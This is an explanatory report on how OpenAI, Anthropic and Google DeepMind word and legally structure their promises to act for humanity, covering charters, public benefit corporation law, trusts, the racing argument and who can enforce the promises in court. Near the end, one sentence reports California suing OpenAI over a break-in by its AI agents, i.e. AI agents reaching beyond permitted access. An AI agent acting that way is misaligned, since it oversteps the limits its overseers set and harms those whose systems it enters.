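# AI developers' claims to act as stewards for all of humanity

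## What AI developers have promised humanity, and the legal forms they use

Several of the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence say they do this work for humanity as a whole. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, says its purpose is to make sure that advanced AI benefits everyone. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has written a similar purpose into its founding documents, and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, publishes one on its website. These are stewardship claims, in which a developer says that it holds or uses its power over AI on behalf of humanity, and not only for its owners.

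Many companies say they serve the public, but OpenAI and Anthropic have also built unusual legal structures meant to hold them to that promise. Both have become some of the most valuable companies in the world. Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026). Yet a group of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic has the right to choose most of its directors. In *Public Good or Private Gain?* (2026), the law professor Maroussia Lévesque compares the leading developers and finds that they all start from the thesis that AI will affect society too broadly for ordinary corporate incentives to govern it.

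Some critics say that a promise to act for all of humanity binds a company only where someone can enforce it in court. Others expect investors' financial interests to override the promise, whatever the documents contain. Still others deny that a company may appoint itself humanity's trustee. To judge between these views, readers need the wording of the promises, which differs between companies and has changed over the years.

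### The original wording

The oldest of the texts is OpenAI's certificate of incorporation, the document that legally creates a corporation. OpenAI filed it in Delaware on 8 December 2015, and a copy appears in OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), with which it registered as a charity in California. The certificate created a nonprofit whose specific purpose was to pay for work on AI technology, from research through to distribution. The results were to benefit the public, and OpenAI would try to open-source them (publish them for anyone to use) "when applicable". The founders barred private profit, dedicated the corporation's property irrevocably to these purposes and gave it no stock. If OpenAI closed, anything left after paying its debts would go to another tax-exempt nonprofit or to a government for a public purpose.

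That certificate mentions neither "humanity" nor "artificial general intelligence". In the registration form, OpenAI described its goal more broadly, as advancing digital intelligence in the way "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole", free of any need to earn a financial return. A later version of the certificate contains OpenAI's current mission statement, "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, which opposed OpenAI's restructuring, based its case on that statement. In a letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI (2025) wrote that its founders had adopted this mission before choosing the nonprofit form. They may well have thought of it that way, but the certificate they filed in 2015 described funding research and, where suitable, publishing the results, rather than an outcome for the entire world.

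The OpenAI Charter, a 2018 statement of principles, set out how OpenAI meant to pursue that outcome. It defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI promised to use any influence it gained over AGI's deployment for the benefit of all, and to avoid uses that would harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power". The Charter's best-known line is "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." OpenAI added that it expected to need a great deal of money and would work to keep the interests of employees and stakeholders from compromising the broad benefit.

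Under the Charter, OpenAI can also fulfill its mission without building AGI itself, by helping others build it. The stop-and-assist clause follows from this. OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. The open letter quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, making the same point: "The true mission isn't for OpenAI to build AGI."

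In one sentence of its certificate, Anthropic undertakes to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". The programmer Willison (2026) compared copies of the certificates that Zach Stein-Perlman had obtained from the State of Delaware, and found that the 2021 original instead contained the phrase "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". The later wording was still in place when the company filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the disclosure document for its stock market listing.

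OpenAI's and Anthropic's statements of purpose are worded similarly but commit the companies to different things. OpenAI names a result, that AGI benefits all of humanity, which another organization could bring about. Anthropic names an activity, developing and maintaining advanced AI, and a manner of doing it. OpenAI's Charter provides for standing aside for a rival, but Anthropic could hardly fulfil its purpose that way. Anthropic can, however, be confident of doing what its statement describes, while no single company can ensure the result OpenAI names.

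Google DeepMind's mission statement is similar to Anthropic's: "Our mission is to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity." DeepMind also says it works "in service of society's needs and expectations". But its legal form is different from Anthropic's, as Lévesque classifies Google and its parent Alphabet as a traditional for-profit corporation.

### Deciding, sharing and answering

Phrases like "for the benefit of humanity" can carry three separate promises. A developer may be promising to decide in humanity's interest what to build, release or withhold. It may be promising to share the gains from AI, as money or as access to the technology. Or it may be promising to answer to humanity, which means accounting for its conduct to people who can do something about it. A company can keep one of these promises and break another. For example, it might hold back a dangerous model at great expense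 and still pass all its profits to shareholders, or give away billions while its directors answer to nobody outside the firm.

All three developers promise to make good decisions, and the Charter is the most specific about it. Anthropic connects the promise to its legal form. In 2023, it explained that its certificate gives the board legal latitude to weigh effects on outsiders alongside stockholders' financial interests, for example when deciding whether to deploy a particular AI system. Directors with this latitude can still decide that stockholders' financial interests outweigh the public interest.

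The developers' definition of sharing has changed most. In its early years, OpenAI mainly meant openness. It told California that it wanted the benefits of AI "as widely and evenly distributed as possible". ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company* reports that OpenAI also told the federal tax authority it would play no role in developing commercial products and would make its research freely available. By the time of the Charter, OpenAI already expected safety and security concerns to reduce what it published.

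The promised benefit has since shifted from openness to money. OpenAI's capped-profit structure, used from 2019 to 2025, limited investors' returns and gave any surplus to the nonprofit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds ordinary equity instead. OpenAI's *Our structure* puts its stake at 26% of the business, worth about $130 billion when the restructuring closed in October 2025. Anthropic's certificate states a purpose but contains no formula for sharing. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that the company has put about 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund and that each of its seven founders has pledged to give away 80% of their own holding. None of these arrangements gives members of the public a share they can claim, and who benefits will depend on what the Foundation, the fund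 and the founders decide.

Of the promises AI developers have made, the promise to answer to humanity has the weakest legal backing. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in a 2017 interview, "The only people we want to be accountable to is humanity as a whole" (quoted in Latsonas 2026, *The Punctilio of Humanity*). But under the bylaws OpenAI filed with California that year, the directors were the corporation's only members, and only the members elected and removed directors. The board therefore answered to itself, under the supervision of state officials. The Delaware Attorney General (2025) says her office represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, and that OpenAI's are "all of humanity". Her oversight does make OpenAI accountable on humanity's behalf, but it depends on one elected official in one American state.

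Anthropic was more guarded, observing in 2023 that stockholders hold the rights to elect, remove and sue directors, and that its legal form did not by itself make directors answerable to anyone else. Its remedy was to make a majority of directors answerable to five trustees as well. The trustees elect their own successors, so humanity has no more of a vote than it had at OpenAI. Google DeepMind promises to serve society's expectations but names no body, inside or outside the company, that could hold it to them.

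### The legal forms

Five legal terms recur in arguments about these promises. A *fiduciary duty* is a legal duty to act loyally and carefully in someone else's interests or for a stated purpose. Lawyers owe one to their clients and trustees to their beneficiaries, as Ethics Unwrapped's *Fiduciary Duty* explains. Courts can be strict about it. In *Meinhard v. Salmon*, a New York case that Latsonas retells, the court held that a man had breached his duty by taking a valuable new property lease for himself without telling his business partner.

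A *charitable nonprofit* is a corporation without owners. It may earn money and cover its costs, but it may not distribute a surplus to private individuals. Latsonas compares it to a cyclist who collects donations to save a library. She can deduct the trip's expenses, and the rest goes to the library. The OpenAI Foundation has had this form since 2015.

A *public benefit corporation* (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns, the interests of people the company affects and a stated public benefit. Under Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, a director meets this duty if the decision is informed, free of conflicts of interest and not so poor that nobody of sound judgment would approve it. Anthropic is a PBC. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), the company's outside lawyers wrote that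 its founders wanted a design that would commit it to safety and still let investors profit.

Trustees ordinarily hold property for particular people, but in a *purpose trust* they hold it to advance a goal. Delaware Code's *Trust for other noncharitable purposes* (2020) allows such a trust even when no identifiable person is the beneficiary, with an appointed enforcer to watch over it. Delaware files the rule under the same heading as trusts for cemeteries, where enforcement is a problem because the dead cannot sue a negligent caretaker. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (the Trust), whose trustees elect a majority of the company's directors, is a purpose trust with the same purpose as the company.

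*Special share classes* let a company attach the right to appoint directors and the claim on profits to different shares. The OpenAI Foundation, for example, owns only about a quarter of OpenAI Group, the public benefit corporation that has run OpenAI's business since October 2025. But its Class N shares let it appoint and remove all of OpenAI Group's directors.

Anthropic's share classes are easy to confuse with OpenAI's because both companies have a Class N. Anthropic's Class N shares normally carry no votes, and strategic partners such as Amazon and Google hold most of them. Special powers come instead with Class T, which gives the Trust its seats on the board, and Class F, which gives the founders 50.1% of general shareholder votes. Class A is the stock the public can buy.

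### Which promises have legal force

A promise in a certificate of incorporation has legal effect. It defines the corporation's purpose, and the company must formally amend the certificate to change it, whereas it can revise a promise on a web page whenever it likes. The main promises are as follows.

| Promise | Where it appears | Legal position |
|---|---|---|
| No private gain; property dedicated to charitable purposes | OpenAI's 2015 certificate | Operative, for the nonprofit |
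| AGI benefits all of humanity | Certificates of the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group | Operative |
| "Primary fiduciary duty" to humanity; stop-and-assist clause | OpenAI Charter | Web page that OpenAI Group has agreed to publish |
| Responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit | Anthropic's certificate | Operative, as one of three interests that directors must balance |
| Giving away 80% of the founders' shares | Pledge by Anthropic's founders | Personal pledge, outside the certificate's statement of purpose |
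| Building AI responsibly to benefit humanity | Google DeepMind's website | Web page only |

The Charter's legal force is unclear. In October 2025 OpenAI signed the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) in return for the state not objecting to its restructuring. Clause 4 requires OpenAI Group to publish the Charter, which it describes as the principles the company will use to carry out its mission. Lawyers could disagree about how much that description adds to the duty to publish. No clause separately requires OpenAI Group to follow the Charter, and the stop-and-assist promise appears nowhere else in the memorandum.

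Its sentence about fiduciary duty has a narrower, legally binding counterpart in clause 5, under which the directors of the nonprofit, the Foundation, owe fiduciary duties to the nonprofit itself, its mission and its "public beneficiaries". OpenAI Group's directors have the balancing duty of any Delaware PBC, except that on questions of safety and security they may consider only the mission. Directors of a Delaware PBC, including Anthropic's, owe no duty to members of the public merely because those people have an interest in the public benefit. Who may sue over any of these duties is contested.

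Developers can also change texts that have formal status. Anthropic replaced its original sentence within a few years, and OpenAI's nonprofit changed its stated purpose from funding research to benefiting all of humanity. OpenAI has now agreed that its business cannot change its stated mission without the Foundation's written approval, and that the Foundation must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before consenting. The mission summary in OpenAI's yearly tax returns has been easier to change, and Fortune (2026) counted six changes in nine filings.

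### Timeline

- **8 December 2015:** OpenAI files its certificate of incorporation in Delaware as a nonprofit.
- **2018:** OpenAI publishes its Charter.
- **2019:** OpenAI creates a for-profit subsidiary, with a cap on investors' returns, under the nonprofit's control.
- **2021:** Anthropic adopts its first public benefit wording and writes a forerunner of the Trust into its investment documents.
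- **2023:** Anthropic announces the Long-Term Benefit Trust.
- **November 2023:** OpenAI's nonprofit board dismisses Altman, who returns to his post within days.
- **9 October 2024:** Delaware's attorney general opens a review of OpenAI's plan to become a public benefit corporation.
- **5 May 2025:** OpenAI announces that its nonprofit will keep control of the business, which Not For Private Gain (2025) cautiously welcomes.
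- **28 October 2025:** OpenAI announces its new structure, with the OpenAI Foundation in control of OpenAI Group.
- **1 June 2026:** Anthropic confidentially submits a draft registration statement for a stock market listing.
- **26 October 2026:** Anthropic files its registration statement publicly.
- **19 November 2026:** Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq after raising $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

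## The developers' case for acting on humanity's behalf

OpenAI and Anthropic both warn that the technology they are building could cause a catastrophe, so each has had to explain why a company that wants to serve humanity should build it at all. Neither has published its reasons as a formal argument, but their leaders' statements since 2015 together form one with four premises and a conclusion.

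1. Someone will build advanced AI, whether or not a particular company takes part. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection of the founders' correspondence, includes a message of May 2015 in which Sam Altman considered whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. His answer was "almost definitely not".
2. The developers at the frontier, meaning those with the most capable models, influence how safe the technology is and how the rest of the industry behaves. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), in *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's description of the character it wants its models to have, call it "better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier" than to leave the frontier to others.
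3. Staying at the frontier takes a great deal of capital. OpenAI (2024) traces to early 2017 its realization that the computing power for AGI would cost billions of dollars.
4. Governments are too slow, or know too little, to direct the work themselves. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), compares them to Treebeard, the Tolkien character who needs a full day to say hello to another tree.
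5. Therefore a careful developer, with a structure that ties it to a public purpose, is better than the likely alternatives.

Anthropic has defended every step, and Askell and colleagues call the strategy "a calculated bet". OpenAI has relied more on arguments about inevitability and the need for capital, and adds its own claim that giving as many people as possible access to AI makes the world safer.

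### The founders' motives

Altman sent his May 2015 message to Elon Musk, who later co-founded OpenAI with him and then sued it. Altman wrote that if AI was "going to happen anyway", it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" at Y Combinator, the start-up investor he then ran. Under his plan, a nonprofit would hold the technology for the world, and the researchers would earn start-up-like pay if the project worked.

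A month later he suggested that five people govern it: himself, Musk, Bill Gates and two other technology founders, Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz. The technology would be used "for the good of the world", and where it was unclear what that meant, "the 5 of us would decide". Musk replied, "Agree on all". The same message called a "distributed" future the safest one, so the earliest plan for OpenAI reflected a fear of concentrated power even though it gave five rich men the final say.

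The fear centered on Google's DeepMind. Musk wrote in February 2016 that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and he said its philosophy was "one mind to rule the world". In September 2017 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research chief, told Musk that he and his colleagues also worried that DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, might create an "AGI dictatorship", according to Internal Tech Emails' *The Tech Emails Files*.

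OpenAI's other founders had the same worry about Musk. In 2017 he demanded a majority of the equity and full control of a planned for-profit company. They refused, saying that giving one person control of the technology would contradict the mission, and he left the following February. OpenAI lost its richest backer as a result, which is some evidence that they meant what they said about concentrated power, though refusing also kept them in charge.

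The emails show a more practical motive too. Greg Brockman wanted to turn the public conversation toward "humanity winning", and thought this was the best way for OpenAI to become a leading research institution. Musk described attracting talent as the whole point of the launch announcement. In January 2016, after an unnamed correspondent warned that publishing AI research openly might increase the danger, Sutskever replied that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He said "open" meant that everyone would share the benefits, and that publishing the science was the right strategy for the time being, partly "for recruitment purposes". Talk of humanity helped the founders hire, though this doesn't make them insincere. The emails became public through a lawsuit, in which both sides had reasons to be selective about what they released.

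Anthropic's founders included people who had led the training of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. In Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), the founders wrote that they started the company because they thought AI might change the world as much as the industrial revolution did, and they were not confident that it would go well.

### Would someone else build it?

Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), gives the fullest defense of the claim that AI is inevitable. He argues that the recipe for powerful AI is simple, so if one company does not build it, others will do so "nearly as fast". He adds that even if every company in the democracies stopped, by agreement or by law, authoritarian countries would continue, and nobody has a way to make them stop.

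This argument better supports the claim that AI will arrive than any claim about when. Amodei wants democracies to deny autocracies advanced chips, which he thinks would slow them by a few years. Democratic countries could then use part of that lead to build AI more carefully. But if governments can gain years this way, the pace of AI is partly a choice, and inevitability cannot excuse every decision about speed. Amodei would answer that export controls hold back a rival, whereas a company that slows down alone gives up its place. He also reports that American policymakers have largely rejected even these modest measures. His claim of inevitability is then a political forecast that the people able to slow AI down, including the heads of leading AI companies, will not do it.

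Another difficulty is that any developer can excuse itself by saying "someone else would do it." Altman said it about Google. Musk, who had left OpenAI, started a competitor, xAI, in 2023. A Chinese laboratory could say the same of all the American ones. A reckless developer can use this reasoning as readily as a careful one, so developers who rely on it must also claim that they will do the job better than whoever would take their place, which most people who start an AI company probably believe about themselves.

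Anthropic does make the further claim, since it is betting specifically on developers that put safety first. To let others check, it publishes Risk Reports on the dangers of its models. According to Anthropic (2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request outside review of these reports since April 2026, and it approves the reviewers. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an assessment of the policy that introduced the reports, welcomed the added transparency but noted that it still depended largely on self-reporting.

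### Influence from the frontier

In 2023, Anthropic gave several reasons why a company that cares about safety must build the most powerful models and not simply study them. The most serious dangers might appear only in systems near human level. Some safety methods work only on large models, and researchers need to see how a method's effects change as models grow. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, convincing evidence will probably have to come from experiments on them. Researchers elsewhere could do some of this work if a developer gave them access, but Anthropic argued that an organization must also know how to build the latest safety research into real products quickly.

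The company also hopes for a "race to the top", in which a commercially successful developer adopts good safety practices and its competitors feel pressure to match them.

This hope is in some tension with the claim that AI is inevitable, because it assumes that a company with almost no influence over whether AI gets built can have a large influence over how. Both could be true, but the influence over how AI gets built needs its own evidence. In *Anthropic - Core Views on AI Safety*, a critical commentary on the 2023 essay, Matuschak asked whether other laboratories would take any notice of Anthropic's safety work, and why. He also found that the essay did not discuss the "enormous net incentives to accelerate" that founders, funders and employees would face.

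Anthropic had hoped that by the time models became very capable, governments would see the dangers and help put in place safeguards too demanding for one company. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, its 2026 explanation of changes to its safety rules, the company judged that some parts of its original theory had worked out and others had not. Amodei does find it encouraging that other AI companies have recently come to support policies Anthropic had backed for years.

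OpenAI's strategy of "iterative deployment" is a clearer example of influence. The company releases successive versions of its models to the public so that society can adapt to each. OpenAI's *Ten years* (2025), an anniversary essay by Altman, says this strategy was controversial at first and is now the industry standard. If he is right, a leading developer can set norms for the others. But people who think public releases speed up the competition will consider this norm harmful, so influence alone is not an argument for being at the frontier.

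### The price of staying there

In June 2017 Sutskever reported that the smallest computing cluster needed to compete had grown 10 to 100 times larger. University laboratories could no longer keep up with Google, as they previously had. The next month he estimated that OpenAI could ultimately build AGI with less than $10 billion of hardware. With enough money, he wrote, OpenAI had "a real chance at setting the initial conditions under which AGI is born".

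OpenAI did not raise enough money from donations. According to Latsonas, Altman told an interviewer in 2017 that OpenAI never wanted to make decisions to benefit shareholders, but said in 2019 that it now needed "some of the benefits of capitalism". OpenAI then adopted its capped-profit structure. Internal Tech Emails records that in October 2020 Altman was still writing that OpenAI could not come close to matching DeepMind without many billions more.

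So the premise is true, partly because of the companies' own spending. The price of a place at the frontier depends on what rivals spend, so each new round of investment raises it for everyone. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) acknowledges that it looks "weird" for OpenAI to buy so much computing power while its revenue is relatively small. He says the company does it to make AI cheap and abundant for everyone.

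Investors also expect a return, and Latsonas asks how shareholder profit, once a threat to OpenAI's mission, became part of the solution. Taylor (2025), chair of OpenAI's board, replies in *Built to benefit everyone* that profit and the mission now advance together, because the nonprofit's stake grows with the business and pays for its philanthropy. That explains how commercial success could fund good works but does not address decisions in which safety and revenue conflict. Anthropic did address them when it announced the Trust in 2023, saying that public benefit and commercial success are compatible in most daily decisions and that it had designed the Trust for the extreme events in which they might not be.

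### Slow governments

Amodei grants that legislation is slow for good reasons. He says that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic could foresee grave dangers but not their exact form, so detailed laws written then might have imposed pointless paperwork while missing the real risks. Anthropic therefore supported laws in California, New York and Illinois that require developers to disclose their safety practices and report serious incidents.

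He now thinks this stage is over. He wants qualified third parties to test powerful models for dangers in four areas: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and the automation of AI research. He also wants government to be able to block a model that fails, much as aviation regulators can ground an airplane.

His own account suggests that governments are slow partly because of the money at stake. He writes that AI promises "literally trillions of dollars per year", which makes even the simplest restraints hard to pass, and he calls this a trap. Companies that raise capital on the scale of OpenAI and Anthropic add to this pressure, and Quartz remarked that he had delivered his warning from "a podium built out of venture capital". Anthropic can reply that it uses its position to argue for regulation, including rules that would bind it, and that it has promised substantial money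 to support its proposals.

The premise also weakens over time. Governments know less than developers partly because developers have not had to tell them much, and disclosure laws reduce that gap. As public bodies gain the knowledge and power to judge AI systems, companies have less reason to make those judgments alone. Some of OpenAI's founders once expected to hand the work over to government entirely. In July 2017 Brockman sketched OpenAI's future as a nonprofit until the end of that year, then a for-profit company, then a "Government project", with two question marks in place of a date for the last step.

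### Broad deployment or caution

The two companies agree on most of this argument but draw different strategies from it. OpenAI treats wide access as a form of safety. Brockman argued in 2016 that if many AI agents have similar capabilities, they can keep any one bad actor in check. In *Built for broad benefit* (2026), OpenAI's most recent statement of its plans, Altman and Pachocki say that they want to give everyone on Earth "a personal AGI" and that a world with widely distributed power is safer.

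Altman supports this with a lesson from GPT-2, an early model whose weights (the numbers that make it work) OpenAI hesitated to publish. He says the worry proved misplaced and led the company to discover iterative deployment. But one harmless release is weak evidence about much stronger systems. Altman also does not claim that access is enough. He expects models to make it easier to create a new pathogen and wants society to prepare defenses that work against any pathogen.

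Anthropic puts more weight than OpenAI on holding dangerous abilities back. In 2023 it said that it generally did not publish research that makes AI more capable, and that it had used its first Claude model for safety research before offering it to the public. Amodei adds that biological attackers may have a strong advantage over defenders. If they do, giving everyone equal tools would not keep the worst users in check, because one successful attack could do more damage than many defenders could prevent. If defenders can keep up, OpenAI's strategy looks much better. Defenders may well fare differently against cyberattacks than against biological weapons.

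OpenAI's version has another weakness. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles that double as justification for OpenAI's business* points out that Altman offers people access to AI without proposing many competing providers. OpenAI could remain the central supplier and still call the result decentralized, even if a billion users had no say in how it ran the service. Anthropic's caution has a similar problem, since a company that withholds a powerful model from the public keeps its own access to it.

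Anthropic's and OpenAI's positions overlap. Anthropic sells its models widely, and Askell and colleagues describe commercial success as central to the company's mission. OpenAI promises to err on the side of caution when it is uncertain, and Altman says it may have to trade some of its users' freedom for safety in the future.

### The racing objection

The most damaging criticism is that companies may create the danger they cite. A group of researchers fears that a careless rival will reach AGI first, so it sets up its own laboratory. To attract money and staff, it must show impressive results. Those results draw more money into the field and alarm rivals, who speed up, leaving everyone less time for testing.

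OpenAI's founders wanted to stop DeepMind from winning, and by July 2017 Sutskever was urging them to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage". By 2023 Google faced at least three serious competitors in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Anthropic and xAI both had founders who had once worked to make OpenAI succeed. This sequence does not prove that OpenAI's creation sped up AI overall, since the technology was already improving and investors might have discovered it anyway, but it is hard to see how OpenAI's creation slowed anyone down.

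Anthropic and OpenAI both acknowledge competitive pressure. Anthropic warned in 2023 that competitive races could lead companies or nations to deploy untrustworthy systems. It also warned that safety-motivated research must not speed up the deployment of dangerous systems. OpenAI's Altman and Pachocki describe commercial and national competition as "hard to escape".

Developers reply that the race would continue even if one of them left it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) makes this argument most fully. Earlier versions committed the company to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable whatever others did. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it cannot promise to follow the recommendations on its own. It argues that if one responsible developer paused while others continued,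 those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it relaxed its commitment because of what it expected rivals to do. It remains free to pause whenever it chooses, and has made some further commitments that apply if it can be confident that its competitors are doing the same.

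GovAI thought it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to maintain commitments it would not follow, but worried that competitors would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. The company had hoped to lead competitors to raise their standards. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that Amodei in effect affirms his commitment to racing when he says that others will go ahead regardless. Amodei's position could be self-fulfilling, because when the head of a leading laboratory calls it "fundamentally untenable" to stop or even substantially slow AI, he makes an agreement to do so a little less likely.

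The developers' reply is a good answer to the demand that a single company quit, but a much weaker defense of racing, because a problem no company can solve alone is a reason to seek a joint solution. Both companies say they want one. Anthropic would prefer third parties to decide which developers' safety arguments are adequate, and Altman and Pachocki call for an international organization that could slow frontier development when necessary. A developer that relies on this reply should therefore work hard for such limits and accept them when they come.

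Whether a careful company does more good than harm by joining also depends on quantities nobody has measured. If its entry brings dangerous systems forward by a year, for instance, its safety work must do more good than everyone else could have done with an extra year to prepare.

### What the argument would justify

If all the premises are true and the developer really is more careful than its rivals, it is permitted to take part in building advanced AI. This is a modest standard, because the company only has to be better than its likely replacements. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that a "wiser and more coordinated civilization" would probably proceed with more caution and less commercial pressure, and that many good and reasonable people disagree with Anthropic's strategy. The permission lapses if the company is no longer more careful than its rivals, or if a public authority becomes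 able to do the job better.

Permission to take part is much less than a right to decide for other people. If a bus driver faints, a passenger may take the wheel and steer to the side of the road. That does not give her the right to choose where everyone is going, even if she drives well. A developer that wanted such a right would need to justify it on other grounds, such as its expertise or the consent of those affected.

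The developers' recent statements mostly accept this limit. Altman writes that key decisions about AI should come from democratic processes and be "not just made by AI labs". Amodei doubts that AI can safely be left entirely to either companies or governments, and wants checks on both. By contrast, under Altman's proposal of June 2015, five men would have decided what was good for the world. The inevitability of AI might have justified their starting a laboratory, but it gave them no authority to make that decision.

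## The view that legal enforcement makes the promise binding

A developer that offers its legal structure as a reason to trust it has to explain who can hold it to its purpose. Hedley, Gandhi, Calvin and colleagues (2025) argued in *Not for Private Gain*, an open letter against OpenAI's restructuring, that someone outside the company must be able to do so in court. They sent the letter in April 2025 to Rob Bonta and Kathy Jennings, the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The signatories included ten people who had worked at OpenAI, professors of corporate law, and three Nobel laureates (the economists Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton).

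OpenAI had announced in December 2024 that a new public benefit corporation would "run and control" its business. The nonprofit would exchange its control for shares and do charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. The coalition accepted that a commercial company might in principle build AGI responsibly. But OpenAI had committed itself to a higher standard and had benefited from being a charity, and it now wanted to drop that commitment under the kind of pressure that had prompted it.

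The coalition argues that the change would remove the only duty to the public that elected officials could enforce. Directors of a nonprofit with OpenAI's mission must put the mission before profit, and an attorney general can sue them if they do not. Directors of a PBC must take profit into account, and only shareholders can sue them over how they weigh it against the public benefit. Those shareholders, the coalition says, have "strong financial incentives to tip that balance" toward returns.

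Other safeguards were at risk too, including the cap on investors' profits, the board's independent majority and the nonprofit's ownership of any AGI OpenAI built. OpenAI had not said whether the new company would honor the stop-and-assist clause. The coalition thought that even an announcement would give little assurance, because a PBC could easily abandon the clause later. Google's experience supports this worry. It featured the motto "Don't Be Evil" in the prospectus for its 2004 stock market listing, but the motto had no legal force, and critics have since accused the company of abandoning it, according to ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026).

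OpenAI once made much the same case as the coalition. In 2019, Greg Brockman said OpenAI had not become a PBC because it needed to write its own rules, including a "fiduciary duty to the charter" and full control by the nonprofit. Investors and employees signed agreements that put the company's obligation to the Charter first, even if they lost money, so the Charter had some contractual backing at the time. Altman told Congress in 2023 that the nonprofit's principal beneficiary was "humanity, not OpenAI investors".

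It is less clear how much the enforceable duty had achieved. *Not for Private Gain* accuses OpenAI of rushing safety tests and of breaking a promise of computing power for safety research, both while the duty was in force. The coalition responded that if OpenAI oversteps a commitment, "the answer is to enforce it". That is a good reason to keep the duty, but it also means a right to sue achieves little if the officials who hold it never use it.

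### Who can act for a charity

A charity has no shareholders to complain when its directors stray from its purpose. Its beneficiaries may be a large and shifting part of the public, so the law has a public official represent them. Latsonas traces this to an old English rule that the Crown oversees the public interest. In *Oberly v. Kirby*, a 1991 case that the coalition relied on, Delaware's Supreme Court held that state law "unambiguously places the burden" of protecting beneficiaries on the attorney general. A California statute makes the state's attorney general primarily responsible for supervising charitable trusts. Both officials supervise OpenAI's nonprofit because it is a Delaware corporation with charitable assets in California.

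The duty that attorneys general can enforce is stricter than the ordinary duty of a company's directors. According to *Oberly*, the people who control a charity with a limited purpose have a "special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets". An act that clearly threatens those goals exceeds the corporation's legal powers and does not bind the charity, even if directors with no personal stake approved it. This puts an attorney general in an unusually strong position, because judges usually defer to disinterested directors of a business.

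An attorney general can also object when a charity does good works outside its purpose. California courts have held that a charity must use its assets for the purposes it received them for, however desirable another use might be. The coalition therefore thought that no price could justify selling the nonprofit's control. It imagined a nonprofit devoted to nuclear safety selling control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to pay for other charitable work. The letter also cites a 2002 dispute in which a charitable trust wanted to sell its controlling interest in Hershey Foods, the chocolate maker. Pennsylvania's attorney general sued to stop the sale, and a state court found that even a premium for control would not make up for the loss.

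Donors and members of the public have far less power. As Latsonas explains, donors cannot ordinarily sue to have a charity spend money as they expected, and beneficiaries cannot sue for a share of the benefit. OpenAI raised $130.5 million in donations as a nonprofit, and most of the donors have no say in court over what became of the money. A practical reason for the rule is that if a charity's beneficiaries are all of humanity, letting each of them sue would create about eight billion possible plaintiffs. The coalition wanted only directors and "parties with a special interest" to be able to enforce the mission alongside the attorneys general.

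Without such a change, enforcement depends on the two officials, who can decline to sue and have many other charities and companies to supervise. They have been active in OpenAI's case. Jennings said her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom", the two won concessions before letting the restructuring proceed in 2025, and California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over a break-in by its AI agents.

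### Who can sue a public benefit corporation

Delaware's rules for PBCs give the public no comparable representative. Sections 362 and 365 of the Delaware Code require directors to weigh the public's interests alongside the stockholders', but this requirement gives them no duty to members of the public. Someone injured by an AI system might sue its developer for negligence, as she could sue any company, but she could not sue the directors for giving humanity's interests too little weight.

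Only shareholders can bring that claim, and section 367 requires them to own at least 2% of the company's shares between them or, if the company is listed, shares worth at least $2 million, whichever is less. This makes PBC directors harder to sue than directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation, where shareholders need no minimum holding to sue on the company's behalf, as a casebook from H2O points out.

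For a company as large as Anthropic, the difference between the two thresholds is enormous. At the offer price of $83 per share (Anthropic 2026), a shareholder needs 24,097 shares to reach $2 million, while 2% of the company would cost about $30 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Anthropic offered 980 million shares, enough for more than 40,000 separate investors to reach the $2 million threshold at that price. The number of shares needed changes with the market, because the holding is valued on the day the suit begins.

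An unlisted PBC is much better protected from suits because only the 2% rule applies. AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) put OpenAI's value at $852 billion while the company was still preparing for a possible listing. A 2% stake would have been worth about $17 billion. The OpenAI Foundation and Microsoft each owned more than that, but an ordinary employee or investor would have needed many other shareholders to join the suit.

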